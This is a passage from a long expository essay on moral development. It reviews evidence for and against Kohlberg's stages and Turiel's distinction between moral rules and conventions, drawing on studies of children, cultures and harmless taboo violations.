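If higher stages are improvements on lower ones, people should be able to tell which is which. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort statements typical of each stage by how sophisticated they were. On the whole, both groups put the stages in Kohlberg's order, though individuals varied a good deal. This is good evidence that the order is not just Kohlberg's taste. However, people might think an argument about social contracts sounds more sophisticated than one about prison without finding it more convincing.

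### What moves people to the next stage

Kohlberg thought people construct each stage when they notice that their present way of thinking does not work. He denied that the stages unfold by themselves as children mature, or that adults teach them, since no parent sets out to teach the stages in order.

One source of such discoveries is *role-taking*, or considering a situation from other people's points of view. Each stage requires more of it. At Stage 1, a child hardly realises that other views exist. At Stage 2, she sees that the druggist and Heinz want different things, and at Stage 3 she can look at both of them as a third person would. Stage 4 requires a view of how laws coordinate a whole society, and the postconventional stages require an idea of how laws ought to do so. Children seem to reach Stage 2 only after making similar progress in logical and social thinking, so role-taking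 may be necessary for moral development. But it does not seem to be enough. Crain expects that many people understand others well but are less advanced in their moral reasoning. A confidence trickster would be an example.

Argument is the other source. Crain imagines a man who says that everybody must obey the law because society depends on it, and a woman who replies that Nazi Germany was well organised. Her reply gives him a reason to doubt that order is all that matters, which might move him a little towards Stage 5. Kohlberg thought that such challenges work best when they come from one stage above a person's own.

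Turiel, then Kohlberg's student, found in 1966 that children changed only slightly after listening to adults' moral judgments. Moshe Blatt, another student, tried discussion instead. He met a class of sixth-graders once a week for twelve weeks and gave them dilemmas to argue about, encouraging arguments one stage above those of most of the class. More than half the children moved up a full stage. When Blatt and others repeated the experiment, sometimes over longer periods, the gains were usually a third of a stage (about 33 points on the interview scale) or less, though still larger than those of control groups.

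In one dilemma that Blatt's class discussed, Mr Jones needs to get his badly injured son to hospital. A stranger refuses to lend his car because he has an appointment, so Mr Jones takes it by force. One boy thought the stranger could be charged with murder if the son died. A classmate pointed out that the stranger had broken no law. The boy could not answer this, but still felt the stranger had done something wrong. Eventually Blatt told him that the stranger had broken God's laws but not the state's. Crain thinks Blatt should have let the boy work out this distinction himself, but believes the boy's struggle prepared him to take it in.

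Blatt's experiments show that this sort of class helps a little, but they don't show why. The children heard more advanced arguments, had to defend their own views and listened to an adult's summaries, and any of these might have caused the improvement. Blatt found that the children who said they were most interested in the discussions changed the most. This fits Kohlberg's theory, but it could also be because interested children pay more attention to the teacher.

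Kohlberg later tried to change groups as well as individuals. He and his colleagues set up a democratic high-school programme whose students at first treated theft as the victim's bad luck. After a year, they saw it as a breach of trust that concerned everybody, which Kohlberg's colleagues scored as a move from Stage 2 to Stage 3. Some of his associates worried that encouraging students to think of themselves as a community was indoctrination. Kohlberg had once rejected indoctrination altogether, but by 1978 he accepted that teachers could argue for particular values, provided that students had a real share in making the rules. This position was closer than his original theory to the view that children learn their norms from adults.

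### Care, justice and sex differences

Kohlberg built his stages from interviews with boys and defined them by ideas of justice. Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) argues that he missed an ethic of *care*, in which people think about who needs help and what they owe to those who depend on them. She thought his scale favoured a male way of thinking over one that suited women better. On this view, a woman who considers how to keep Heinz's marriage and the druggist's goodwill intact might score at Stage 3, however carefully she has thought.

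Most of the evidence contradicts the charge that the scale is biased against women. Snarey and Samuelson report that studies have found no significant bias in the current interview scoring, and that women score slightly higher than men on the DIT.

Women and men differ a little in which kind of reason they use. *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (Jaffee and Hyde, 2000) combined the results of earlier studies and found that women used more care reasoning, by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and men used more justice reasoning, by 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.28 means that the average woman uses more care reasoning than about 61 per cent of men, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that their findings do not strongly support the claim that care is predominantly a women's orientation or justice a men's one. The study characteristics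 they examined explained only 16 or 17 per cent of the variation in results, so it remains unclear why some studies find larger gaps than others.

Gilligan's other claim, that care is a separate moral concern, has held up better. Kohlberg replied that his idea of justice already included care, but a nurse who divides her time equally among her patients may be perfectly just and still fail the one who is frightened and needs her to stay. Snarey and Samuelson, who are sympathetic to Kohlberg, conclude that neither principle reduces to the other and that his dilemmas and scoring manual do not adequately represent care. They also cite brain scans showing partly different activity when people consider care and justice problems. The scans add little support, because two applications of a single principle could also produce different activity.

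### The stages in other cultures

John Snarey reviewed the cross-cultural studies in 1985 and found the first four stages in virtually every cultural group. He also found some principled reasoning in all complex societies with developed education systems, including India, Japan and Taiwan. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also found that the available data met the criteria for a strict stage model across cultures. A 2007 review by Gibbs and colleagues again supported the order of the stages. Gibbs and Snarey had both worked with Kohlberg, which is a reason for some caution, but no review seems to have found a society whose members go through the stages in a different order.

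The highest stages are harder to defend. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* objects that Kohlberg's ranking of individual principles above tradition and law conflicts with the values of collectivist cultures. Kohlberg could answer that people in any culture may criticise its laws. But Snarey and Samuelson report that researchers outside the Western world have found genuine ethical principles missing from his theory and scoring manual. A scorer who does not recognise such a principle may mistake it for loyalty to the group and record Stage 3 or 4. The rarity of Stage 5 in some places may therefore be partly due to the manual, and nobody can tell how much without rewriting it.

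### From judgment to action

People who reason well about morality do not always behave well, and Kohlberg did not expect them to. But he did expect behaviour to become more consistent at higher stages, because the standards are steadier. The laws that people consider at Stage 4 change less often than the feelings of others, which they consider at Stage 3.

Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and found that moral reasoning and moral behaviour are related overall. Snarey and Samuelson cite his review as showing that moral reasoning significantly predicts helping, resisting temptation and staying out of trouble with the law. Crain, citing the same review, finds the evidence on consistency and delinquency less clear-cut. Blasi thought researchers needed to consider other factors, and one may be how much a person cares about living up to her own judgments. A later nine-year study found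 lower rates of delinquency among young people with higher moral reasoning scores, but it also found that the influence ran both ways, so getting into trouble may itself hold back moral reasoning.

Students who took part in the Berkeley Free Speech Movement in 1964 showed more postconventional reasoning than a matched group who did not take part. Researchers did not find the same difference in some other protests. The explanation offered was that those protests did not involve moral principles. This may be true, but it is an easy explanation to give after seeing the results.

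Kohlberg eventually concluded that a person's stage was not enough to predict how they would act. He returned to Piaget's distinction between heteronomy and autonomy and at first treated them as two halves of each stage. When he found that people did not pass through the halves in a fixed order, he called the halves *types* instead. Someone of type A relies on authority and sees rules as fixed, while someone of type B sees rules as adaptable and treats other people as equals. A person can belong to either type at any stage.

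The most striking evidence for the types comes from 26 students who had taken part in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. The experimenter told them to give another person increasingly powerful electric shocks for wrong answers. The victim was an actor and there were no shocks. None of the type A students refused to go on, whereas 86 per cent of the type B students refused, whatever their stage. Among those whose type was unclear, 18 per cent refused. Kohlberg thought type B students refused because they saw what was right and also felt responsible for doing it. But with 26 students in three groups, 86 per cent may be only six people out of seven. The definition of type B also includes not relying on external authority, so it is not very surprising that these students were readier to disobey an experimenter.

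Rest made moral judgment one of four components of moral behaviour. A person must also notice that a situation raises a moral question, want to do the right thing more than she wants other things, and persist until she has done it. A failure in any one component is enough to prevent the action, which helps explain why stage and conduct are only loosely connected. The connection is also hard to test, because a researcher has to measure all four components.

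### Do reasons come first?

Kohlberg assumed that people's reasons lead them to their judgments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that a quick, emotional intuition usually produces the judgment, and that people look for reasons afterwards, mainly when someone asks for them. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin describe a dramatic shift in the study of morality towards theories of this kind, which treat justifications as "more or less irrelevant".

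Kohlberg's own findings give Haidt some support. If a person can use Stage 4 reasons either to defend the theft or to condemn it, the stage does not explain which side she takes. Something else must, plausibly her immediate feeling about the dying wife or about burglars. The boy in Blatt's class also supports Haidt, because he kept his opinion after losing his argument about the stranger with the car.

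But the boy was bothered that he could not explain his opinion, and he came away with a distinction between breaking the law and doing wrong that he could apply to other cases, rather than just another excuse. Haidt's view also does not easily explain why people's reasons change in a regular order over twenty years. He could say that they are only getting better at defending themselves with experience. The interview cannot rule this out, because the researcher asks for reasons after hearing the judgment. A better test would look for people whose reasons change before their judgments do.

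Dahl and Srinivasan regard the question as open. They note that researchers who study children have mostly given reasoning the central role, while leading researchers on infants and adults have emphasised intuition. Each group has probably found what its methods are good at detecting, since people are unlikely to rely on intuition as infants, reasoning as children and intuition again as adults. Dahl and Srinivasan recommend studying emotion and reasoning together from childhood to adulthood.

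### From stages to schemas

The greatest difficulty for Kohlberg's theory was still that the same person often reasons at very different stages on different dilemmas. People also tend to reason at a lower stage about problems in their own lives than about invented ones like Heinz's. Kohlberg's theory holds that people move from one stage to the next quickly, so these transitions cannot explain all of the variation.

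Elm and Weber describe Kohlberg's stages as "hard" and Rest's as "soft". Kohlberg holds that a person is at one stage at a time, except when moving to the next, while Rest holds that a person always uses several adjacent stages and develops by using the higher ones more and the lower ones less. If a woman thinks about her own interests when buying a car and about the law when serving on a jury, that is a problem for Kohlberg's theory but is what Rest would expect.

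Rest and his colleagues later replaced stages with *schemas*, general patterns of ideas that people use to make sense of a social situation. They identified three in answers to the DIT. The personal-interest schema covers Stages 2 and 3, the maintaining-norms schema covers Stage 4, and the postconventional schema covers Stages 5 and 6. People don't have to acquire the schemas one at a time or give one up to use another.

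The schema theory fits the evidence better than Kohlberg's sequence of stages, but it is also harder to disprove. Kohlberg's theory would be seriously undermined if many people skipped a stage, whereas the schema theory would fail only if people did not, on average, use the postconventional schema more as they grew older and better educated. The schemas are also coarser than the stages. A boy who wants Heinz to save his wife so that she can look after the children and a boy who wants it because Heinz loves her both fall under the personal interest schema, although Kohlberg had placed them on different levels.

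Rest and his colleagues still called themselves Kohlbergians because they agreed that individuals construct their own moral ideas and that postconventional thinking develops after conventional thinking and is better. No study of development can establish that it is better, since people may also come to hold worse views as they age, so this claim needs a philosophical argument. Rest's group also kept Kohlberg's view that people reach moral principles through convention, which Turiel rejected.

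## Turiel: how children tell moral rules from conventions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel set out to show that Piaget and Kohlberg were mistaken about how children first understand rules. They held that small children have a single idea of what a rule is and separate morality from convention only later, which Turiel called a "differentiation" model. If they were right, a three-year-old would see no deeper difference between the ban on hitting and the ban on wearing pyjamas to school.

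His alternative, *social domain theory*, holds that children have separate kinds of social knowledge from early childhood. He developed it with Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and Melanie Killen, among others. The moral domain covers harm, fairness and rights. The conventional domain covers the shared practices that help a group run smoothly, such as dress codes, table manners and forms of address. In MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory*, Nucci gives the example of what students call a college teacher. "Professor" is no better in itself than "Ms", and it is the right word only where people have agreed to use it, whereas a punch hurts regardless of what people have agreed.

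*Origins and Development of Morality* (Killen and Smetana, 2015) traces this narrow definition of morality, which leaves out laws, customs and personal desires, to philosophers in the tradition of Kant. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976) also found a precedent in the sociologist Max Weber, who separated custom, convention and ethics. Most of Weber's contemporaries ate the same sort of breakfast by custom, without being required to. Convention required them to dress and greet one another in the accepted way, and they met with disapproval if they didn't. A group could insist on such a convention without claiming that it had any ethical authority. Another sociologist, Émile Durkheim, had defined morality as respect for society and its rules, which makes it impossible to ask whether children tell moral rules from conventions.

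### Two cases and five questions

Turiel could not ask a four-year-old directly whether a rule was moral or conventional, so he based indirect questions on two ideas from philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgments are universalisable, which Turiel took to mean that they apply to everyone in similar circumstances, including people in other places and at other times. Alan Gewirth had argued that moral requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply regardless of a person's wishes or an institution's practices. If Gewirth was right, shoving is still wrong when a headteacher drops the rule against it. Researchers call this property *authority independence*, and they call the answers to questions about rules, permission and other places *criterion judgments*.

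The table shows the answers Turiel expected about two misdeeds. The reasons in the last row are invented examples of the kinds he predicted.

| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if there were no rule against it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong if the teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at another school that had no such rule? | Yes | No |
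| Why is it wrong? | She could get hurt. | You're supposed to wear proper clothes, and the teacher would tell you off. |

The test can also produce answers that contradict Turiel. A child who thought "wrong" just meant "forbidden by adults" would answer no to the three middle questions in both columns, because permission would remove the only thing wrong with shoving. A child who thought every rule was sacred, like Piaget's younger marble players, would answer yes to all three, even about pyjamas. Only a child who distinguishes the two kinds of rule should give different answers in the two columns.

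Nucci describes a four-year-old girl who told a moral rule from a convention when an interviewer asked her about things that had just happened at her preschool. A boy called John had hit another child too hard. The girl knew of a rule against it, but said that hitting hard would still be wrong without the rule, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry." Some other children had been noisy. She knew of a rule against that too, but said the noise would be all right without it, and her reason was that there would then be no rule.

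Researchers class a judgment as moral or conventional by the child's answers to the first four questions. They record the child's reasons separately, which gives them a partial check on Turiel's account. If children had said that hitting was wrong everywhere but only because teachers dislike it, that would have counted against the account.

### What preschoolers answer

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, Turiel and his colleagues ran many studies of this kind. Their moral cases included hitting, stealing and destroying someone's property, and their conventional cases included chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling the teacher by her first name. Most children answered as Turiel had predicted.

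In the best-known of the early studies, pairs of researchers visited ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. One researcher recorded each misdeed and how people reacted to it. The other found a child who had seen it and asked whether it would have been wrong if there were no rule against it. A judge who did not know the hypothesis then classified the events as moral or conventional from written descriptions. In Nucci and Turiel's preliminary report, the judge's classification matched the child's in 43 of 46 cases. The published study, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1978), reported 83 per cent agreement between children and researchers. With two categories of roughly equal size, guessing would produce agreement about half the time. The evidence is also stronger because the children judged real events, not stories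 a psychologist had written to make the difference obvious. But a child who has just watched somebody cry may find it easier to think about harm than one who only hears about it.

*Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011) cites this study and a 1981 study by Smetana as showing that children distinguish firmly between familiar moral and conventional issues by age four. In 1990, Smetana and Braeges found the beginnings of the distinction in the third year of life. The youngest children who made it did so only when asked whether an act would be wrong in other places, and the other distinctions came later. Children therefore seem to acquire the parts of Turiel's test one at a time. As they get older, they also extend the distinction to issues they have not experienced themselves.

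According to a research summary by Smetana and colleagues (2012), children distinguish the two kinds of rule at three and do so more reliably by four, at least for familiar and typical cases. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports more than a hundred supporting studies. But many of them used similar questions about similar misdeeds, so they are not a hundred independent tests. As *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) observes, the moral examples almost always involved someone who had clearly been harmed, and researchers still disagree about less typical cases and about other cultures.

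A recent experiment casts some doubt even on the typical cases. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, showed 62 American four-year-olds short videos of misdeeds. The children rated hitting, pushing, pulling hair and tearing up a picture worse than breaches of convention such as wearing pyjamas to school. The researchers also asked 30 of the children whether each act they had called bad would be okay if their teacher said so. These children answered "not okay" 70 per cent of the time for the harmful acts and 64 per cent for the breaches of convention, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An earlier study with four-year-olds had given the same result.

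These answers look more like Piaget's picture of fixed rules than like Turiel's. Perhaps some children did not want to change their minds after saying that an act was bad. Nearly a third of the answers also accepted a teacher's permission to hit or push, which is odd because few children of this age accept it in other studies. This makes it more likely that some children were just going along or were confused by the question. The children clearly did treat harm as worse, and *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* also reports a difference in bodily arousal. The evidence that four-year-olds take harm more seriously is stronger than the evidence that they understand that moral rules hold regardless of authority, since answers about authority seem to depend more on how the researcher asks.

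### What an authority can and cannot permit

A child who says that a teacher cannot make hitting all right may still respect teachers. She may think that their authority comes from their job and covers only some matters. *Children's Reasoning About Authority in Home and School Contexts* describes a study in which 70 children in the first six grades judged various people who gave commands, either to settle a dispute about whose turn it was or to enforce a conventional rule. At home, children paid more attention to a person's position in the family than to whether the person was an adult. More of them accepted the authority of a younger sibling whom a parent had put in charge than that of a knowledgeable adult whom nobody had put in charge. If they had thought of authority as simply the power of big people over small ones, they would have chosen the adult.

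Studies by Damon and by Laupa give some evidence that even preschoolers reject certain immoral commands. But respect for adults still affects what children think about conventions. In *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, Nobes and Pawson told 129 children aged four to nine stories that varied whether adults or children made, broke or changed a rule. The children thought it less acceptable for a child than for an adult to break or change a rule, and thought conventions invented by adults were harder to change than those invented by children.

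In a study published in 1993, Nucci and Turiel asked children from religious families whether God could make hitting or stealing all right. Many said that not even God could, but they took a different view of practices specific to their own religion. Nucci concluded that even deeply religious children base morality on criteria independent of God's word. Madeline Reinecke told the German broadcaster DW that she had found something similar in younger children. Children aged four to six and seven to nine tended to think that God could not change widely shared moral judgments, such as that it is wrong to stamp hard on another child's foot.

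Nucci's conclusion goes further than these answers justify. A boy who says that stealing would be wrong even if God commanded it may be unable to take the question seriously, because he sees goodness and God's will as inseparable and believes that a good God would never command it. The answers do show that he distinguishes stealing from breaking a rule about worship, which God could have made differently. That is enough to support Turiel's theory, which is about whether children separate moral rules from conventions, not where they think morality comes from.

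### How children might learn the difference

Turiel's explanation is that small children can observe that breaking a moral rule has different consequences from breaking a convention. Suppose a boy grabs a toy truck from a girl and she cries. Her distress follows directly from what he did, and would have followed at another school or with the teacher out of the room. Later he eats a biscuit in the corner where the class keeps its blocks. Nothing happens until the teacher tells him that food is not allowed there, and at home nobody objects when he eats in the same way. From many such experiences, he could learn that some acts are wrong because of what they do to people, while others are wrong only where somebody has made a rule against them.

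Nucci and Turiel's preliminary observations from four of the ten preschools fitted this account. They recorded 48 moral events and 50 conventional ones. Only adults responded to 46 of the 50 conventional events, and in three of the other four a child was copying what an adult had just said. Adults gave commands or asked for proper behaviour in 71 per cent of the conventional events. They stated a rule in 24 per cent and mentioned classroom order in 13 per cent, so a child who wanted to know the point of a convention usually had to work it out alone.

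Children were much more active when someone had been wronged. Outside one school where the teachers did not respond to any moral events, children alone responded to 62.5 per cent of them, adults alone to 17.5 per cent, and both to the remaining 20 per cent. The children who responded were nearly always the victims. About two-thirds of their responses were emotional, such as crying or angry commands, and a third were physical, such as hitting back. When adults responded, they often gave a reason based on people's needs, or encouraged the victim to tell the other child how she felt.

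At this point Nucci and Turiel thought the evidence supported Piaget's view that children learn morality mainly from one another. The full study gave this view less support. Adults and children responded to moral events equally often, although adults still started almost all the responses to breaches of convention. Children could therefore learn as much about morality from what adults say about harm as from seeing a victim cry.

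Nucci and Turiel also argued that children could not be learning the difference between moral rules and conventions from how strongly adults reacted. Observers rated the intensity of adults' responses, and the average was almost the same for moral events (1.42) as for conventional ones (1.45).

Recent observations at home suggest that, with younger children, adults' manner does vary with the kind of rule. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, followed 26 families in the western United States. Observers filmed most of the children at 14, 19 and 24 months, for two and a half hours each time, and recorded 1,861 occasions when a mother tried to stop or criticised something her child was doing. In 120 of these, the child had hurt someone or was about to, usually a parent, sibling or pet. In 699, the child was in some danger,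 for instance from climbing on furniture, and in 1,042 the child was only causing inconvenience, for instance by spilling food.

| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mothers' commands that were direct | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Share of mothers' interventions that were physical | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
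| Mother gave way or compromised | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |
| Child protested in words | 3% | 5% | 7% |

Mothers were firmest about harm to others, and children also complied fastest in these cases. The risk of serious injury doesn't explain the mothers' firmness, because on average the children put themselves in greater danger than they put other people. Dahl suggests several other reasons. Mothers consider the rule against harming others especially important. They also can't prevent a toddler from biting someone the way they can block the stairs with a gate. And a child who falls off a sofa learns from the pain, but one who bites his sister feels none, so he depends on other people's reactions to learn that he has done something wrong.

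The reasons mothers gave also varied with the kind of misdeed. In 63 per cent of the harm cases where the mother gave a reason, she mentioned harm to others. But mothers gave reasons on only 41 per cent of all occasions. If they did so about as often for harm as for other misdeeds, an average child heard that something would hurt somebody about once in six hours of observation. Toddlers encounter victims' reactions and their mothers' firmness much more often than that.

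Dahl's observations fit Turiel's explanation in one important way. If feedback teaches children to tell moral rules from others, they must hear different things about different rules before the age at which they can reliably do so, and the children Dahl observed did. But the observations don't test the explanation directly, because breaches of convention made up only 2 per cent of what the observers recorded, and Dahl left them out of the comparison. All the children had an older brother or sister at home, and most of the parents had been to college, so other toddlers may have different experiences.

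A social-learning theorist could accept all these figures but disagree with Turiel about what they mean. Children may learn that hitting is different from breaking a convention because adults say that it hurts and refuse to give way, not because they work it out from the victim's tears. The tears and the adult's words tend to occur together in ordinary life, so observation alone cannot show which matters. An experiment could introduce children to an unfamiliar act and vary the response. Some children would see a victim upset while adults say nothing, and others would hear an adult talk of harm when nobody seems upset. Turiel's explanation would look much stronger if only the children who saw the victim's distress went on to say that the act would be wrong even with a teacher's permission.

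### What children still have to learn

A four-year-old can know that the rule about pyjamas depends on the school without knowing why schools have such rules. In *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), Turiel described seven levels in how people understand convention, from about the age of six to the mid-twenties. People accept one basis for conventions, reject it at the next level, and then accept another. Children of six or seven, for instance, think people should use titles such as "doctor" because that is what people do. A year or two later they notice that not everybody does it, and conclude that it doesn't matter. Later they accept conventions as rules made by people in authority, and in early adolescence they dismiss them as mere expectations. Eventually most see conventions as ways of organising a society, doubt this for a while, and finally value them because they help people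 to coordinate.

This explains why teenagers can seem to be going backwards. A boy of thirteen who says that calling teachers "sir" is pointless still respects rules as he did at eleven, but he has rejected his earlier reason for following this one and hasn't yet found a better one. On Kohlberg's scale, his remark might look like evidence about his moral reasoning, but Turiel would treat it as evidence about his understanding of convention. The boy may oppose bullying as firmly as ever.

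Children also learn to recognize a *personal domain* of choices that neither affect other people's welfare nor disrupt social order, such as whom to have as a friend or what to write in a diary. Parents and adolescents often argue about its boundary. A mother may see an untidy bedroom as a breach of the household's rules, while her daughter sees it as her own affair, even if they agree completely about what is moral. Nucci and Smetana have used such conflicts to study how young people develop a sense of autonomy. Piaget thought autonomy came from agreeing on rules with equals, but in the personal domain it comes partly from establishing where other people's rules do not apply.

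Many situations belong to more than one domain. Queuing for cinema tickets is a convention, since people in some countries take turns in other ways or not at all. But where people do queue, pushing in takes an unfair advantage over everybody behind, which is a moral wrong that depends on the convention. Whether a child sees this depends on which part of the situation she notices and how well she understands both morality and convention. Nucci recommends that teachers work out which domain or domains an issue belongs to before they plan a lesson. Pupils will learn little about justice from debating dress codes, or about convention from debating whether to steal to help somebody in need.

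Dahl and Srinivasan describe three ways in which children's moral views change after the preschool years. First, children develop their ability to weigh competing considerations. Older children are more willing to make exceptions, for instance by accepting that it is sometimes all right to share unequally or not to help someone. An experimenter who took unconditional answers as a sign of maturity would therefore rank these older children below the younger ones. Second, children acquire new concerns, for example with political rights or divine commands. Third, they learn facts that make an existing concern relevant to something new. A child may think a rule against bringing peanuts to school is just a convention until she learns that a peanut could kill one of her classmates. She can then see the rule as moral without any change in her principles.

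### What is left of the stages

If Turiel's results hold, preschoolers are not at a general stage in which "wrong" means only "punished" or "forbidden". The results are much weaker evidence against Kohlberg's claims about adolescents and adults. Turiel asked about clear cases, in which a child needs to consider only one thing, whereas Kohlberg asked about conflicts, so the two methods may show a six-year-old's best and worst reasoning. In the Heinz dilemma, a person can see that saving a life and obeying the law are different concerns and still not know how to weigh them.

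Nucci proposes that Kohlberg's stages describe how people of different ages try to coordinate several kinds of social knowledge. This would explain why so many people give answers from different stages on different dilemmas, since the dilemmas draw their attention to different kinds of knowledge. It would also explain why young children can give reasons based on welfare or fairness, which Kohlberg associated with much later stages. On Turiel's account, children already have moral concerns, and in adolescence they come to better understand society and how its rules bear on those concerns.

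This flexibility means that almost any pattern of answers could fit the theory. If someone appeals to rules where the theory predicts an appeal to harm, a defender can say that the rules were more prominent in her mind. To avoid this, researchers would have to specify in advance which features of a dilemma belong to which domain and how prominent each one is. The theory also needs to explain the regular order of stages that Kohlberg found over twenty years. That order may come from the conventional domain, where Turiel himself describes levels that follow one another in sequence. If so, his theory keeps stages but limits them to that domain.

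A stage confined to a single domain must still be unified, and the results for fairness cast doubt on that. Turiel's moral domain contains both harm and fairness, but the four-year-olds Yucel and colleagues tested rated taking more than one's share of chalk as no worse than wearing pyjamas to school, even when both children in the story had done equal work to fetch the chalk. When the researchers asked whether the unfair acts belonged with the harmful ones or with the breaches of convention, 28 of the 62 children put them with the harmful ones, about what guessing would produce. In an earlier study, children judged unfairness more severely when the experimenters made the victim's suffering plain. That supports Turiel's idea that children reason from visible consequences, but it also suggests that a four-year-old's moral domain is mostly about people getting hurt, and that fairness becomes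 a full part of it only later, if at all.

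## Does the moral–conventional distinction hold across cultures and for unusual cases?

Turiel's theory makes a modest claim, that children treat hitting another child differently from wearing pyjamas to school, and a bold one, that all rules divide this way for adults and children in every society. If the bold claim is true, people will judge an act as they judge hitting whenever they see harm, injustice or a violation of rights in it, and as they judge wearing pyjamas to school whenever they see none of these. The bold claim would be false if some people believed that eating a certain food was wrong everywhere, whatever anybody said, but that it hurt no one. The modest claim could still be true of their children.

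### Korea, Nigeria and elsewhere

Studies from several continents support the modest claim. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) lists studies that found Turiel's pattern of answers among Korean children, Ijo children in Nigeria, Chinese preschoolers, and children, teenagers and adults in the Virgin Islands.

These results have little bearing on the bold claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in Turiel's tradition have mostly kept to typical cases in other countries too, and in their more recent cross-cultural work they did not ask participants whether anyone was hurt. Questions about only typical cases, such as stealing and table manners, don't show what people think of acts that are harmless but shocking.

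Even ordinary examples sometimes give a different result. In a 1987 study, Nisan questioned children in traditional Arab villages in Israel about mixed-sex bathing and about calling a teacher by his first name, which was one of Turiel's examples of a convention. The children said that both were wrong in other places too, and would be wrong even if an authority allowed them. Turiel and his colleagues disputed the study, and many other studies found otherwise, but it suggests that an act can be a typical convention in California and not in a Galilean village.

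### Fish, chicken and the souls of the dead

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller made the first influential challenge to the bold claim, also in 1987. They interviewed orthodox Hindus who lived around a medieval temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, and Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups thought it wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog, and their further answers showed that they considered this a moral matter. They disagreed about a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death, and about a widow who ate fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, but the Indians thought both were serious moral offences and treated hardly anything as mere convention.

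Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about facts, not about what morality is. The Hindus believed that a son who ate chicken so soon would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that fish was a "hot" food that might lead the widow to have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. An American who shared these beliefs might also object to the son eating chicken.

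This reply is plausible, but it weakens Turiel's view. Children can see that a girl is crying, but adults have to tell them that a dead man's soul has missed salvation. In Bhubaneswar, then, children must learn much of what makes an act immoral from other people, which is closer to the social-learning view than to Turiel's. The reply also holds only if the beliefs produced the judgments. A Hindu might know the doctrine about fish and still condemn the widow mainly because widows don't eat fish.

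### Offences that hurt nobody

In a study published in 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Koller and Dias tried to settle the matter by asking people about what Haidt called "harmless taboo violations". In one story, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cook the body and eat it. In another, someone uses the national flag to clean a toilet in private. After each story, the researchers asked whether anyone was hurt, who, and how. They compared people in Philadelphia with people in two Brazilian cities, the fairly wealthy and westernised Porto Alegre and the much poorer Recife.

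People in Recife were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences, and people in Porto Alegre came in between. But class mattered much more than city. In all three cities, poorer participants moralised more than richer ones, so the bold claim may fail even within the city where a psychologist tests it.

But Haidt's questions differed from Turiel's. He asked whether anybody should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be wrong in a country where people often did it. Turiel's colleagues reject the question about punishment because people punish breaches of convention too. Haidt did not ask whether an authority could permit the act, so his study cannot establish that people judged harmless acts wrong regardless of authority, although Stich (2019) counts it as showing this in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*.

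Royzman, Landy and Goodwin proposed another explanation for the difference between classes. To say that pyjamas at work would be acceptable if everyone agreed to allow them, a person has to imagine living under different rules. In a 2014 experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that such harmless acts would still be wrong under different rules. The researchers suggested that Haidt's poorer participants had the same difficulty, but did not test this by recruiting people from both classes. The experiment is more useful as a general warning about hypothetical questions. The four-year-olds who told Yucel and colleagues that a teacher could not permit pyjamas may also have found it hard to set the real rule aside.

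Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues used offences similar to Haidt's, including defecating in a Buddhist temple, and also asked whether anyone was harmed. They avoided the main weakness of Haidt's research by keeping closely to Turiel's questions about authority and other places. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many of the acts they themselves called harmless. This is the best evidence against the view that people treat every harmless offence as a breach of convention.

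Turiel had already found such a case. In 1991, he, Hildebrandt and Wainryb asked American high-school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Many of those who objected to abortion or pornography said that it caused harm, as the theory predicts. But a substantial number said that incest was wrong in every country, whatever the law, and they typically justified this by custom or by what is biologically, psychologically or religiously normal. Turiel and his co-authors chose to reserve the word "moral" for more typical judgments. This protects the definition only by making it a decision about how to use a word, whereas Turiel had co-written ten years earlier that the meaning of morality "is something discovered, not stipulated".

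### Spitting at the dinner table

Shaun Nichols thought that strong feeling, rather than harm, made people treat a rule as independent of authority. In 2002 he tested this with disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as a dinner guest spitting in his glass of water before drinking it. He asked whether this would be OK if the hosts had said that anyone could spit in their food or drink. People answered much as they did about hitting, although they gave disgust as their reason. Those who were easily disgusted rated such acts as more serious and were less willing to let the hosts permit them. American children also said that the acts would be wrong elsewhere, but college students did not, although the moral–conventional distinction predicts that people who treat a rule as independent of authority will also apply it elsewhere.

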